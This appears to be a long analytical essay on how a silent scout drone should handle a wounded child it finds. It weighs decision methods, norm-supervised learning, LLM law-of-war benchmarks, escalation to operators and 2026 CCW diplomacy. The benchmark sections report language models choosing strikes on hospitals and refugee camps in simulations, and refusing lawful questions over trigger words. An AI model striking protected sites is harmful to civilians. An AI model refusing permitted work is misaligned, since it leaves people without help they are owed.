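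Ordering the goals works well when many actions satisfy the first goal equally, as when a maze has several harmless routes. But survival chances are seldom exactly equal. With the child strictly first, the drone would choose C even if it improved the child's chance by only one in a thousand and was certain to expose the patrol. The commander could make the ordering less strict by treating chances within 0.1 of each other as equal, though someone would have to choose that threshold. B and C would then tie on the first goal, and the drone would choose B because it does better on the second.

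| Method | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | C | B | B |
| Same, with a penalty of 0.4 for breaking silence | A | A | A |
| At most a 5% chance of exposure, then fewest expected deaths | B | B | B |
| Child strictly first | C | C | C |
| Patrol strictly first | A | A | A |

Given the same facts, each of the three actions is best under at least one method. Choosing a method is therefore partly a choice about whom to protect, and the commander should have as much say in it as the engineer.

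### A planner that can suspend its norms

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) developed a planner for robots that cannot obey all their norms at once and whose actions have uncertain outcomes. Engineers write each norm as a formula about time, such as "at every moment, all rooms are clean", and give it a weight. At each step, the planner can keep a norm or suspend it. Suspending a norm adds its weight to a total penalty, and the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. Each step counts 99% as much as the one before, so later violations add slightly less to the total.

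They tested the planner in a simulation of a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. It had up to four norms:

- Keep the rooms clean (weight 1).
- Do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Avoid damage to the robot (weight 200).
- Do not injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).

The last norm covers standing by as well as causing harm, which makes it a fair model for the duty to the child.

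In the first scenario, the robot had only the cleaning norm, which it could not fully obey because the person kept making messes and the battery ran down. It cleaned for as long as it could and then recharged. In the second, vacuuming a puddle would have damaged the robot, for a penalty of 200, so it let the water evaporate, for a penalty of 2.97. In the third, there was broken glass on the floor, and the person had a one-in-eight chance of changing rooms at each step. Leaving the glass for a single step would have added a penalty of at least 5,001, so the robot vacuumed it up despite the damage.

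The fourth scenario resembles the scout's choice. The robot could warn the person about the glass, but the person was on the phone. There was a 0.8 chance that the call would still be going on when the robot arrived, so the expected penalty for interrupting was 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor permanently added 100. The total of 103.96 was less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass where it was. If the researchers had given damage a weight of 100 instead of 200, vacuuming would have had the lower penalty, and the experiment provides no way to determine which weight is right.

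The method suits a duty that a party may delay but not drop, because suspending a norm adds a penalty at every step. If each minute without a report adds a penalty of 1, with the same discount, the total is about 11 after 12 minutes of silence and about 33 after 40. The planner would therefore favour reporting at the first safe moment, without a separate fallback rule. However, the discount makes the fortieth minute count only about two thirds as much as the first, although a child who is still bleeding may be in more danger by then. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

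They also acknowledge that people have to set the weights in advance and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and 20 give more than a million. The most serious limitation for the scout is that the planner needs the true probabilities, which nobody in the example knows.

### Supervisors for learned behaviour

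Many robots get their policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards for good results and gradually learns behaviour that earns more rewards. These policies can work well but are hard to inspect.

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added a "normative supervisor" to such a program. This separate module uses the defeasible logic described earlier to check which available actions comply with a set of norms. The program follows its learned policy as far as the norms allow. The researchers tested this on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, which must not eat ghosts even though eating them earns points. They report that the program can follow a near-optimal policy while the supervisor enforces the norms, and that the logic shows how the supervisor reached each conclusion.

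Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues explain in a 2022 follow-up that if engineers train ethical principles into the policy itself, they must retrain it from scratch each time they change a norm. With a separate supervisor, a commander could change the scout's silence period without altering the software that learned to fly and search.

A supervisor that checks only the next action cannot keep the program out of situations where every action breaks a norm. A scout might fly into a deep valley where its radio cannot reach the base, and only then find the child. Neufeld's dissertation therefore also describes using the supervisor to guide the learning itself. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* turns the supervisor's verdicts into penalties, which the program learns from as a separate objective alongside its ordinary rewards. The program can then learn to stay out of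 the valley. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) analyses and improves these techniques and adds one called violation counting.

Fallback duties are also a problem for many basic methods of safe learning, according to AIhub, a website about AI research. A method that only teaches a program to avoid violations gives it no guidance once a violation has happened.

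Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapted a technique called restraining bolts in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. Their version minimises penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance, and in their case studies it handled fallback duties, exceptions and duties with time limits. The difference would matter for the scout, which might learn to skip the early report if engineers rewarded it for making a late one.

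Alcaraz's 2026 system, which pairs a learning program with a rule-based adviser, continues this line of work. Much of the testing has used Pac-Man, where the program can see every ghost, so the results are weak evidence of how such a system would perform in a drone that cannot see the enemy's receivers.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Many people would object to deciding the child's case by adding up deaths. Doing so makes the child and the soldiers interchangeable. It also leaves out who caused the wound and who made promises to whom, both of which matter in the moral dispute over risk to soldiers and civilians.

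Adding people's losses together can lead to a different choice than comparing people one at a time. If exposure would kill two soldiers on average, choosing B over A raises each soldier's risk of death by about 0.3 percentage points and the child's chance of survival by 30 points. Each soldier loses far less than the child gains, so a person who compares them individually can prefer B to A.

Going from B to C raises each soldier's risk by another 3 points and the child's chance by 10. The child still has more at stake than any one soldier, which favours C, but the six soldiers' combined risk rises by 18 points, which favours B. The objection to trading lives by number is therefore weak against sending the message, but strong when the drone has to choose between leaving and staying.

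The figures also look far more exact than they are. Nobody measured the 1% chance of exposure, but a planner would treat that guess just like a measurement. Engineers can partly address this by using ranges. If the survival chances stay as assumed and exposure would kill between one and six soldiers, a 0.1% to 5% chance of exposure under B gives a total between 0.40 and 0.70, which at worst equals A's. A 2% to 30% chance under C gives a total between 0.32 and 2.10, a range too wide to show whether C is better than A or B.

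Another worry is that weights hide moral judgements inside technical settings. Kasenberg and Scheutz published the vacuum robot's weights, which make an injured person 200 times as serious as a damaged robot, so readers can dispute that ratio. A learned policy contains no such list. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) argues that expressing obligations in logic makes the trade-offs more transparent than adjusting rewards does. It presents one algorithm that checks whether a program has the right obligations and another that changes a policy to meet them, and illustrates both on simple grid worlds.

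A decision made without numbers still implies how much weight each life gets. With two expected deaths, a commander who chooses A over B lowers the child's chance of survival by 0.30 to prevent 0.02 expected deaths among the soldiers. Without some other reason, such as the promise, this means valuing a soldier's life at 15 times the child's. A simple order to keep silent can imply the same judgement without anyone noticing.

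Weighing outcomes numerically is probably more useful before take-off than in the air. A drone in flight would act on whichever guesses somebody had loaded, but a commander who sees how the totals change when the guesses do can choose a sensible limit or notice that a guess needs checking.

### Language models as judges

Someone has to turn "as far as military considerations allow" into numbers or conditions before a planner or a rule-based program can use it. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can use the phrase as written. It could process the order, the treaty and a description of the camera image, and recommend an action even in a case nobody foresaw.

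But a scout drone under radio silence cannot consult a language model in a data centre, because sending the request would break that silence. The model would have to be small enough to run on the drone.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five kinds of civilian site, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one of these strikes in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%.

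Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate how many civilians each strike on a civilian or dual-use site would kill. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a model that behaved acceptably at first could become more dangerous as the crisis went on.

The breach rates make unlawful strikes look more common than they were, because each simulation involved about 250 choices. Even Llama 3.1 averaged only 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. Drinkall acknowledges that half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that there is no human baseline. Still, even one unlawful strike on a hospital is unacceptable, and the models chose such strikes without being tricked by their instructions.

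*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Each model had to write a plan, and its compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the plan met.

| Model | Compliance with the law of war |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% |
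| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini (small) | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 31.0% |

The three small models are the only ones here that might fit on a drone. The main obstacle to using them is that they break the law in most cases, and their scores fell to between 7.5% and 14.5% when Li and colleagues compressed them further to save memory. Without that compression, they took about 30 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because their limit is five seconds, but the delay matters little to a child who would otherwise wait 40 minutes for a report.

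A language model can also discuss the law correctly in a plan that breaks it. In one scenario, rebels hold a building next to a maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan ruled out tank fire that might bring the building down on the hospital, but included sniper fire at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that some of these vehicles stood in the courtyard beside the hospital, where an explosion could kill the people the limit on tank fire was meant to protect.

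Three of the nine models, including the top two, also graded the answers, their own among them, using checklists written by experts in military law. In a check on 27 scenarios, five models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklists and 71.1% without the checklists. A model on a drone that had to interpret "military considerations" for itself would be closer to the models working without checklists.

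Models score higher on multiple-choice tests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly older models on 519 questions based on US military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Some small models did well, including Llama 3 8B at 88.7%. The models were better at identifying facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values, which is discouraging for the scout because its problem is almost entirely about competing values. Picking the right rule from three options is also much easier than noticing unprompted that a rule applies.

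### Sensitivity to wording and missing facts

Some models refuse lawful questions because of their wording. Johns and colleagues found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger refusals, although no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. In Li and colleagues' tests, all three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. In Drinkall's simulations, moving the crisis to another region did not significantly change the number of civilian strikes. He asks for more tests with varied prompts.

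A refusal is not a safe result for the scout. If the model declines to answer because the mission order mentions enemy soldiers, the drone gets no recommendation and will probably carry on in silence, leaving the child to wait 65 minutes.

Missing information lowers decision quality more. When Li and colleagues removed 40% of the sentences from each scenario, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 60% removed it fell to 0.52. Replacing 40% of the facts with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48. The models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to base their plans on the simple facts that remained, such as troop numbers, or to follow one report and ignore the one that contradicted it. A scout with detailed information about its own order and almost none about the child's wound or the enemy's receivers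 could make the same mistake.

### No test of a duty to help

All the legal tests focus on what a force must not do. Drinkall scores only strikes, so sending aid does not improve a model's score. The violations that Li and colleagues list are mainly excessive force, attacks on protected sites, attacks on civilians and banned weapons. The hospital in their sample scenario shelters more than 800 wounded civilians and other noncombatants, but the task covers only how to avoid harming them. Johns and colleagues discuss categories such as civilian harm and the treatment of prisoners, but none that covers collecting or caring for the wounded.

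*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help with obvious violations, such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. This is reassuring about misuse, but a program that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the test doesn't show whether a model would carry out a humanitarian duty such as reporting a wounded child.

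The closest test of failing to act comes from military planning in general. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The models had to write the analysis that a military staff prepares before choosing a course of action. Another model then marked each analysis against requirements written by experts, 1,257 in total. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. The 20 models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so recent models also have this weakness.

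About 60% of the failures to meet a requirement were omissions, whereas only 1.6% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. The models met 58% of the requirements when a document stated the answer outright, but only 33% when they had to infer it. One of these harder requirements is that the analysis point out the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a possible change of regime. The commander's problem with the scout is similar, because the silence order does not mention wounded children and somebody has to notice that it affects them.

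MA-Bench's results suggest that a model reviewing the scout's orders would often not mention, unless asked, that the scout might find a wounded child. The benchmark does not test compliance with the law of war, however, and it has no human-written analyses for comparison.

Before take-off, the commander can easily consult a large language model and have a lawyer check the answer. Li and colleagues found that having models reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. They suggest telling a model to list three critical legal constraints before it recommends a plan. A commander could apply the same idea to the wounded by telling the model to list everyone the drone might find who would need help, and what the order allows the drone to do for them, though none of these studies has tried this.

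## When to ask a human and what to do if nobody can be asked

Many people would say that a human should decide whether the drone reports the child. Engineers call passing a decision from a machine to a person escalation. With an open link, the operator looks at the picture and chooses. The silence order forbids the scout from sending the operator a request, even though it could still receive the answer.

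Asking for permission also gains very little, because a useful request has to include what the drone has found and where. Once the operator has read it, the base knows about the child and can send medics, so the drone has in effect already carried out action B, the single short message. An enemy receiver can take a bearing on a request as easily as on a report, so asking exposes the patrol to the same risk. The operator can still decide what happens next, such as whether the drone should stay overhead (action C).

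The commander therefore has to decide before take-off whether the drone may break radio silence, even to ask for instructions. A human still makes that decision, but without knowing whom the drone will find.

### Involving the operator without a question

The drone has detected a casualty, and people at base may know when the patrol is out of danger. Suppose the base broadcasts a short coded message every five minutes that either allows or forbids casualty reports. The operator sets the message according to the patrol's situation, and the drone applies it to anyone it has found. If the patrol reaches safety 12 minutes after the sighting, the broadcast at 15 minutes allows the drone to send its report. Medics reach the child 25 minutes later, which is 40 minutes after the sighting instead of 65.

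The base should send these messages on every flight, whether or not there is a casualty, so that the enemy learns nothing from their timing. The enemy could trace the signal to the base, but may already know where it is.

This only works if the operator knows how the patrol is doing, and the patrol may be keeping silent too. If a missing broadcast counts as a refusal, an enemy could also keep the drone quiet by jamming the broadcasts. An operator who doesn't know about the child cannot judge how much danger the wound justifies, so the drone needs separate instructions about the severity of injuries.

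### What triggers a request, and what happens next

On some flights radio silence is only a precaution, and the commander may let the drone contact the operator. The order then has to list the events that justify a request, and the drone must be able to detect each of them. Sensible triggers include a casualty confirmed by two reasonably independent looks and a conflict between two equally strong rules that the software does not resolve. A single unconfirmed alarm is a poor trigger, since about half of such alarms were false in the earlier example.

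The message should give the position, the time of the sighting, the visible signs of injury, any visible weapon and the software's confidence. It should also state what the drone will do if nobody answers, and when. It should leave out the patrol's position and the purpose of the flight.

A longer signal gives the enemy more time to take a bearing. To mark a point within a square 20 kilometres wide to the nearest ten metres, the drone must distinguish 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million positions, which takes 22 bits. With codes for the other details, error correction and proof of the sender's identity, the message might come to 256 bits. A slow radio that sends 1,200 bits a second could send this in about a fifth of a second, but would need more than five minutes for a 50-kilobyte photograph. The operator would like the photograph, but the coded message is safer for the patrol.

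While it waits for an answer, the drone can circle or fly on. Circling draws attention to the child. If it flies on at 15 metres a second, it is 2.7 kilometres away after three minutes and needs another three to return. The mission order should therefore set a short deadline for the answer.

The drone also needs to distinguish an operator who has not answered from a message that never arrived, so the base should acknowledge receipt automatically. Suppose each message has an 80% chance of getting through and a 1% chance of exposing the patrol. If the drone repeats the message once when it receives no acknowledgement, the chance that the base learns of the child rises to 96%. The chance of exposure rises to about 1.2%, because the drone sends a second message only 20% of the time. This assumes that acknowledgements always get through. If the enemy jams them, the drone will resend every message,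 so the order should cap the number of attempts.

If the deadline passes without an answer, the drone takes its default action. Silence from the operator should never count as approval for a riskier action, such as staying overhead.

### Three defaults

The drone needs a default action for when it has asked and received no answer, or was never allowed to ask. It could continue in silence (A), send one short report (B) or, as a new option, return early. Suppose the direct flight home takes 15 minutes instead of the planned 40.

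| Default | Medics reach the child after | Orders it breaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 65 minutes | None | The child waits longest |
| One short report | 25 minutes | Radio silence | The enemy may find the patrol |
| Return early | 40 minutes | Route and task | The patrol loses the rest of the reconnaissance |

Continuing is the most predictable default. The patrol can plan around it, and an enemy gains nothing by staging a casualty. It is also the easiest to defend when a transmission would probably lead the enemy to the soldiers. Its weakness is that a commander can adopt it by doing nothing, without anyone having considered the child.

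The short report brings help soonest and lets the drone finish its search. It suits flights where the danger is low, or where the drone will soon reach a place where a bearing on its transmission would reveal little.

Returning early keeps the radio silent and gets help to the child 25 minutes sooner than continuing the search. If the child's chance of survival falls steadily from 0.6 with help after 25 minutes to 0.3 after 65, it is about 0.49 after 40, so returning prevents about 0.19 expected deaths compared with continuing. That advantage disappears if abandoning the search raises the chance of losing all six soldiers by more than about 3 percentage points, which is quite possible when an enemy unit is moving towards them. Returning is better than sending the short report if the message has more than about a 2% chance of getting all six killed, before counting the harm from leaving the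 search unfinished.

An early return saves little time if the drone is already near the end of its flight, or so far out that the direct route home is almost as long as the rest of its planned route. The enemy could also stage a casualty to send the drone home, leaving the patrol without warning of later threats.

### Deciding before take-off

A commander doesn't have to choose one default for the whole flight. The danger of a transmission changes with the drone's distance from the patrol, and the case for accepting that danger depends on how badly hurt the person seems to be. Suppose the scout first searches near the patrol and then crosses a ridge, beyond which a bearing on the drone reveals much less. The commander could fill in a table like this one, which is invented:

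| Danger from a message | Flight phase | Heavy bleeding or no movement | Moving, no heavy bleeding visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Any | Return early if help comes at least 20 minutes sooner; otherwise continue | Continue and mark the footage |
| Unknown | Near the patrol | Same as above | Continue and mark the footage |
| Unknown | Beyond the ridge | Send one short report | Report on the last leg home |
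| Slight | Near the patrol | Fly on for five minutes, then report | Fly on for five minutes, then report |
| Slight | Beyond the ridge | Report at once | Report at once |

Severity makes no difference in the last two rows, because a wounded person is entitled to care with the least possible delay and a slight danger is a weak reason to withhold it. The right-hand column describes only what the camera can show, because a person who is moving may still be bleeding internally.

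In the example, the child is bleeding and nobody knows how likely the enemy is to find the patrol. If the drone is still near the patrol and the bleeding looks heavy, the drone follows the table and flies home, because a direct flight brings help 25 minutes sooner. Another commander might reasonably require a saving of at least 30 minutes, in which case the drone would continue. The priority rules described earlier can encode either choice.

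The table is only as reliable as the information used to make it. If take-off slips by two hours, the patrol may have moved, so the commander should give the table an expiry time. The soldiers should know what the table allows before they choose a hiding place. A medical officer can judge better than the commander how much 20 minutes matters to someone who is bleeding heavily.

### How well people judge in this role

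Evidence is mixed on whether human supervisors judge well whenever the communication link is open, and most of it comes from tasks other than rescue. If they do judge well, decisions made in advance would be a poor substitute for their supervision.

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it noticed 97%. An operator who waits for casualty alarms would probably be worse at spotting a child the software had missed than one who watched the video.

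Bad advice can also lead people to abandon a good judgement. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people in a simulated drone task to identify enemies and civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were not trained operators and no real lives were at stake, but it still seems wise to have the operator record a judgement of the picture before seeing the drone's recommendation.

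Training may help, though a little knowledge of AI can lead people to rely on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or a machine. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too heavily, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

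The wait for an operator grows faster than the number of drones. Suppose each request takes an operator four minutes on average, and each drone sends one request per 40-minute flight, at random times. Five drones keep the operator busy 50% of the time, and eight drones 80%. If handling times also vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request as 4 × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. The wait is 4 minutes with five drones and 16 minutes with eight. With eight drones, one with a three-minute deadline would usually fall back on its default, so the commander's table would matter even with the radio on.

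Field trials suggest that one person can supervise far more machines when the machines seldom need a decision. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the workload of a person commanding more than 100 robots in military exercises. The workload often passed the overload threshold, but only for short periods. Even short overloads are a problem for casualty reports, because shelling a village wounds many people at once.

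Response times vary widely even for simple tasks. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of a self-driving car when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. An operator who must inspect a picture and find out about the patrol will need minutes. The deadline should allow for slow responses as well as typical ones, and the army should measure response times with its own operators.

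Distance can weaken concern for a victim. In the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), 65% of participants obeyed orders to give what they believed were the strongest electric shocks to a man in another room. The share fell to 40% when he was in the same room and 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Researchers have disputed Milgram's methods, and his participants thought they were hurting someone themselves. A drone operator may also see a victim more clearly than a soldier a few hundred metres away would. But a coded message such as "casualty, confidence 0.9" removes most of what makes a bleeding child hard to ignore, which is a drawback of keeping messages short.

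### What the rules on human control require

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its users intended must stop or get further input from its operator. The 2023 version excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the scout. Its rule on stopping would also work badly for the scout because, as with Arkin's governor, doing nothing does not help the child.

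The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) by consensus on 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that the United States wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgement.

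An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called on states to limit a system's duration, area and number of attacks, reduce automation bias, and ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The last measure would allow the scout drone to follow the commander's table, because a human has authorised every entry. If the drone broke its silence based on its own estimate, with no such entry, it would be changing its mission.

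According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to ethics, predictability, and design and development. Losing the reference to design and development would matter most for a scout drone, because engineers decide much of what it can do for the wounded long before a commander gives an order.

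Delegates also argued over word order. A civil-society participant reports in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* that "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United States led the push for the change, supported by the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Egypt objected that states might then claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device. Ireland and Norway secured an additional sentence requiring humans to judge which measures are needed to comply with IHL and to carry them out, however they exercise control.

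That sentence supports making decisions in advance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists, among the questions for the 2025 talks, whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects a target. Turkey answered yes in September 2026. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate says that the text does not require constant direct human control and allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. On this view, a commander exercises human judgement about wounded civilians by considering them and writing instructions for them, but not by merely ordering silence.

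### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to set a deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The ICRC also wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Khaama Press names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the states that formally proposed treaty negotiations.

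The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The experts received a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. A News reports that in 2028 they will recommend what legal form the instrument should take. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president explained that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead.

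About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits and that Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

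The opponents do not reject human control itself. In the United Nations' September transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate says human control is important for compliance with IHL but that each state should choose its form. Austria's delegate replies in effect that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and warns that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Austria's worry applies to the scout, because two armies could both claim to keep humans in control even if one had given its drones a table for casualties and the other had given them only an order to stay silent.

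The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In a statement quoted by A News, it urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a General Assembly committee in October. If the weapons convention fails to produce a treaty, states could negotiate one elsewhere, including in the General Assembly.

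### Whether these texts cover an unarmed scout

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target and cause death without a human operator intervening. The scout carries no weapon and engages nobody, so on its own it doesn't fit this description.

The scout might fall within the definition as part of a network. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, while the final wording could include a sensor that only feeds data to one. The group's chair recorded that whether a system is covered depends on its capability, not its purpose. If the scout's pictures went directly to an autonomous missile launcher, the army might therefore have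 to review the scout's legality as part of a weapon. The article notes that it is unclear whether states intended this.

Even then, the review would probably concern whom the network might attack. The December draft deals with weapons and their effects and contains nothing about wounded people a system finds. The chair's summary of the final report describes prohibitions, human control, risk reduction and accountability, all in relation to weapons. The new mandate covers the same subject. The UN General Assembly acknowledges in resolution 80/57 that new technologies could help protect civilians better in some circumstances, but the passage creates no duty to use them that way.

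A binding protocol based on the September text would therefore probably leave the child's case under the existing duties to search for, protect and care for the wounded.

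## Testing the drone before use and answering for what it does

Article 36 of Protocol I requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review is the one occasion existing law gives states to notice, before a drone flies, that it has no procedure for dealing with the wounded.

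### Who has to carry out a legal review

Article 36 binds the parties to Protocol I. Whether customary law extends the duty to other states is doubtful, partly because so few states seem to comply. *Keeping up with conflict* (The Strategist, 2019) reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) finds only two states outside the Protocol that do so, Israel and the United States. The US government treats its reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

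Buchan argues that Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, also requires them to review new equipment before their armies field it. This review would come later than one under Article 36 and cover only IHL, but IHL includes the duties to the wounded.

A state that buys its drones must carry out its own review. It cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another state's approval.

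### Whether an unarmed scout counts

If the scout is not part of a weapon system, it has to qualify as a means of warfare. Buchan quotes a common definition of that term as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A surveillance system meets the definition if it collects and processes information for targeting, but one that only maps terrain does not.

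The scout drone in the example looks for the enemy while a patrol hides. It probably falls outside Article 36 if its footage only helps the soldiers avoid the enemy, but the article does apply if intelligence staff also use the footage to choose artillery targets. One drone could easily serve both purposes in the same week, so a cautious state would review it.

Lawyers disagree about what Article 36 covers. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) calls it overly simplistic to say the review covers only weapons. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Interpreting Article 36*, also reads the article broadly, but limits it to technology that armies design or use to cause damage or injury. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the scout would probably not be reviewed there. The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* advises developers who are unsure whether a device is a weapon to ask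 the reviewing authority.

Article 36 covers only what is "new", so software updates raise the question of whether another review is needed. Buchan would require one only after a material change, such as turning defensive software into software that attacks enemy networks. A lighter airframe would not count. A reviewer might approve a new casualty detector without another review because it does nothing to the enemy, although it could change how many wounded people the scout finds. The Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* describes a final stage of review that monitors legality while the system is in use, which would be more likely to catch such a change.

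### What the review should ask about the wounded

The wording of Article 36 suits attacks better than failures to help, so a reviewer could approve the scout without ever considering casualties.

That would be too narrow a reading. According to Buchan, reviewers must consider the equipment's normal or expected use and every rule of international law that binds the state. Armies send scouts to places where people get hurt, so finding a casualty is part of the expected use. The reviewer should ask whether the party can use the drone as intended and still meet its duties to the wounded, which leads to more specific questions:

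- How often does the drone fail to recognise a wounded person?
- When and from where can it report without exposing the people it is scouting for?
- What does it do if its order doesn't mention casualties?
- Who receives the report, and may they pass it to medics?
- Does the drone replace soldiers or crewed aircraft that could have helped?

The last question reflects the concern of Sparrow and colleagues about uncrewed systems that cannot help survivors.

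A reviewer can also approve equipment with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians from fighters well at low speed in good weather, but much worse at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist based on those results. For the scout, a reviewer could allow silent flights only if the order specifies what the drone should do about casualties and when the silence ends.

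States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers considered the wounded. Reviewers depend on test results, and Buchan warns that a good record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement".

### A test plan for the case

A test of the scout should vary at least four things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| The child's visibility | In the open by day; half under a blanket; at night; no child, only a red coat or someone asleep |
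| The link | Silent but able to receive; open both ways; jammed |
| The patrol's exposure | Slight; serious; unknown; serious at first, then slight after 12 minutes |
| The order's wording | "Do not transmit"; "silent until 14:20, then report casualties"; a full table of instructions for casualties |

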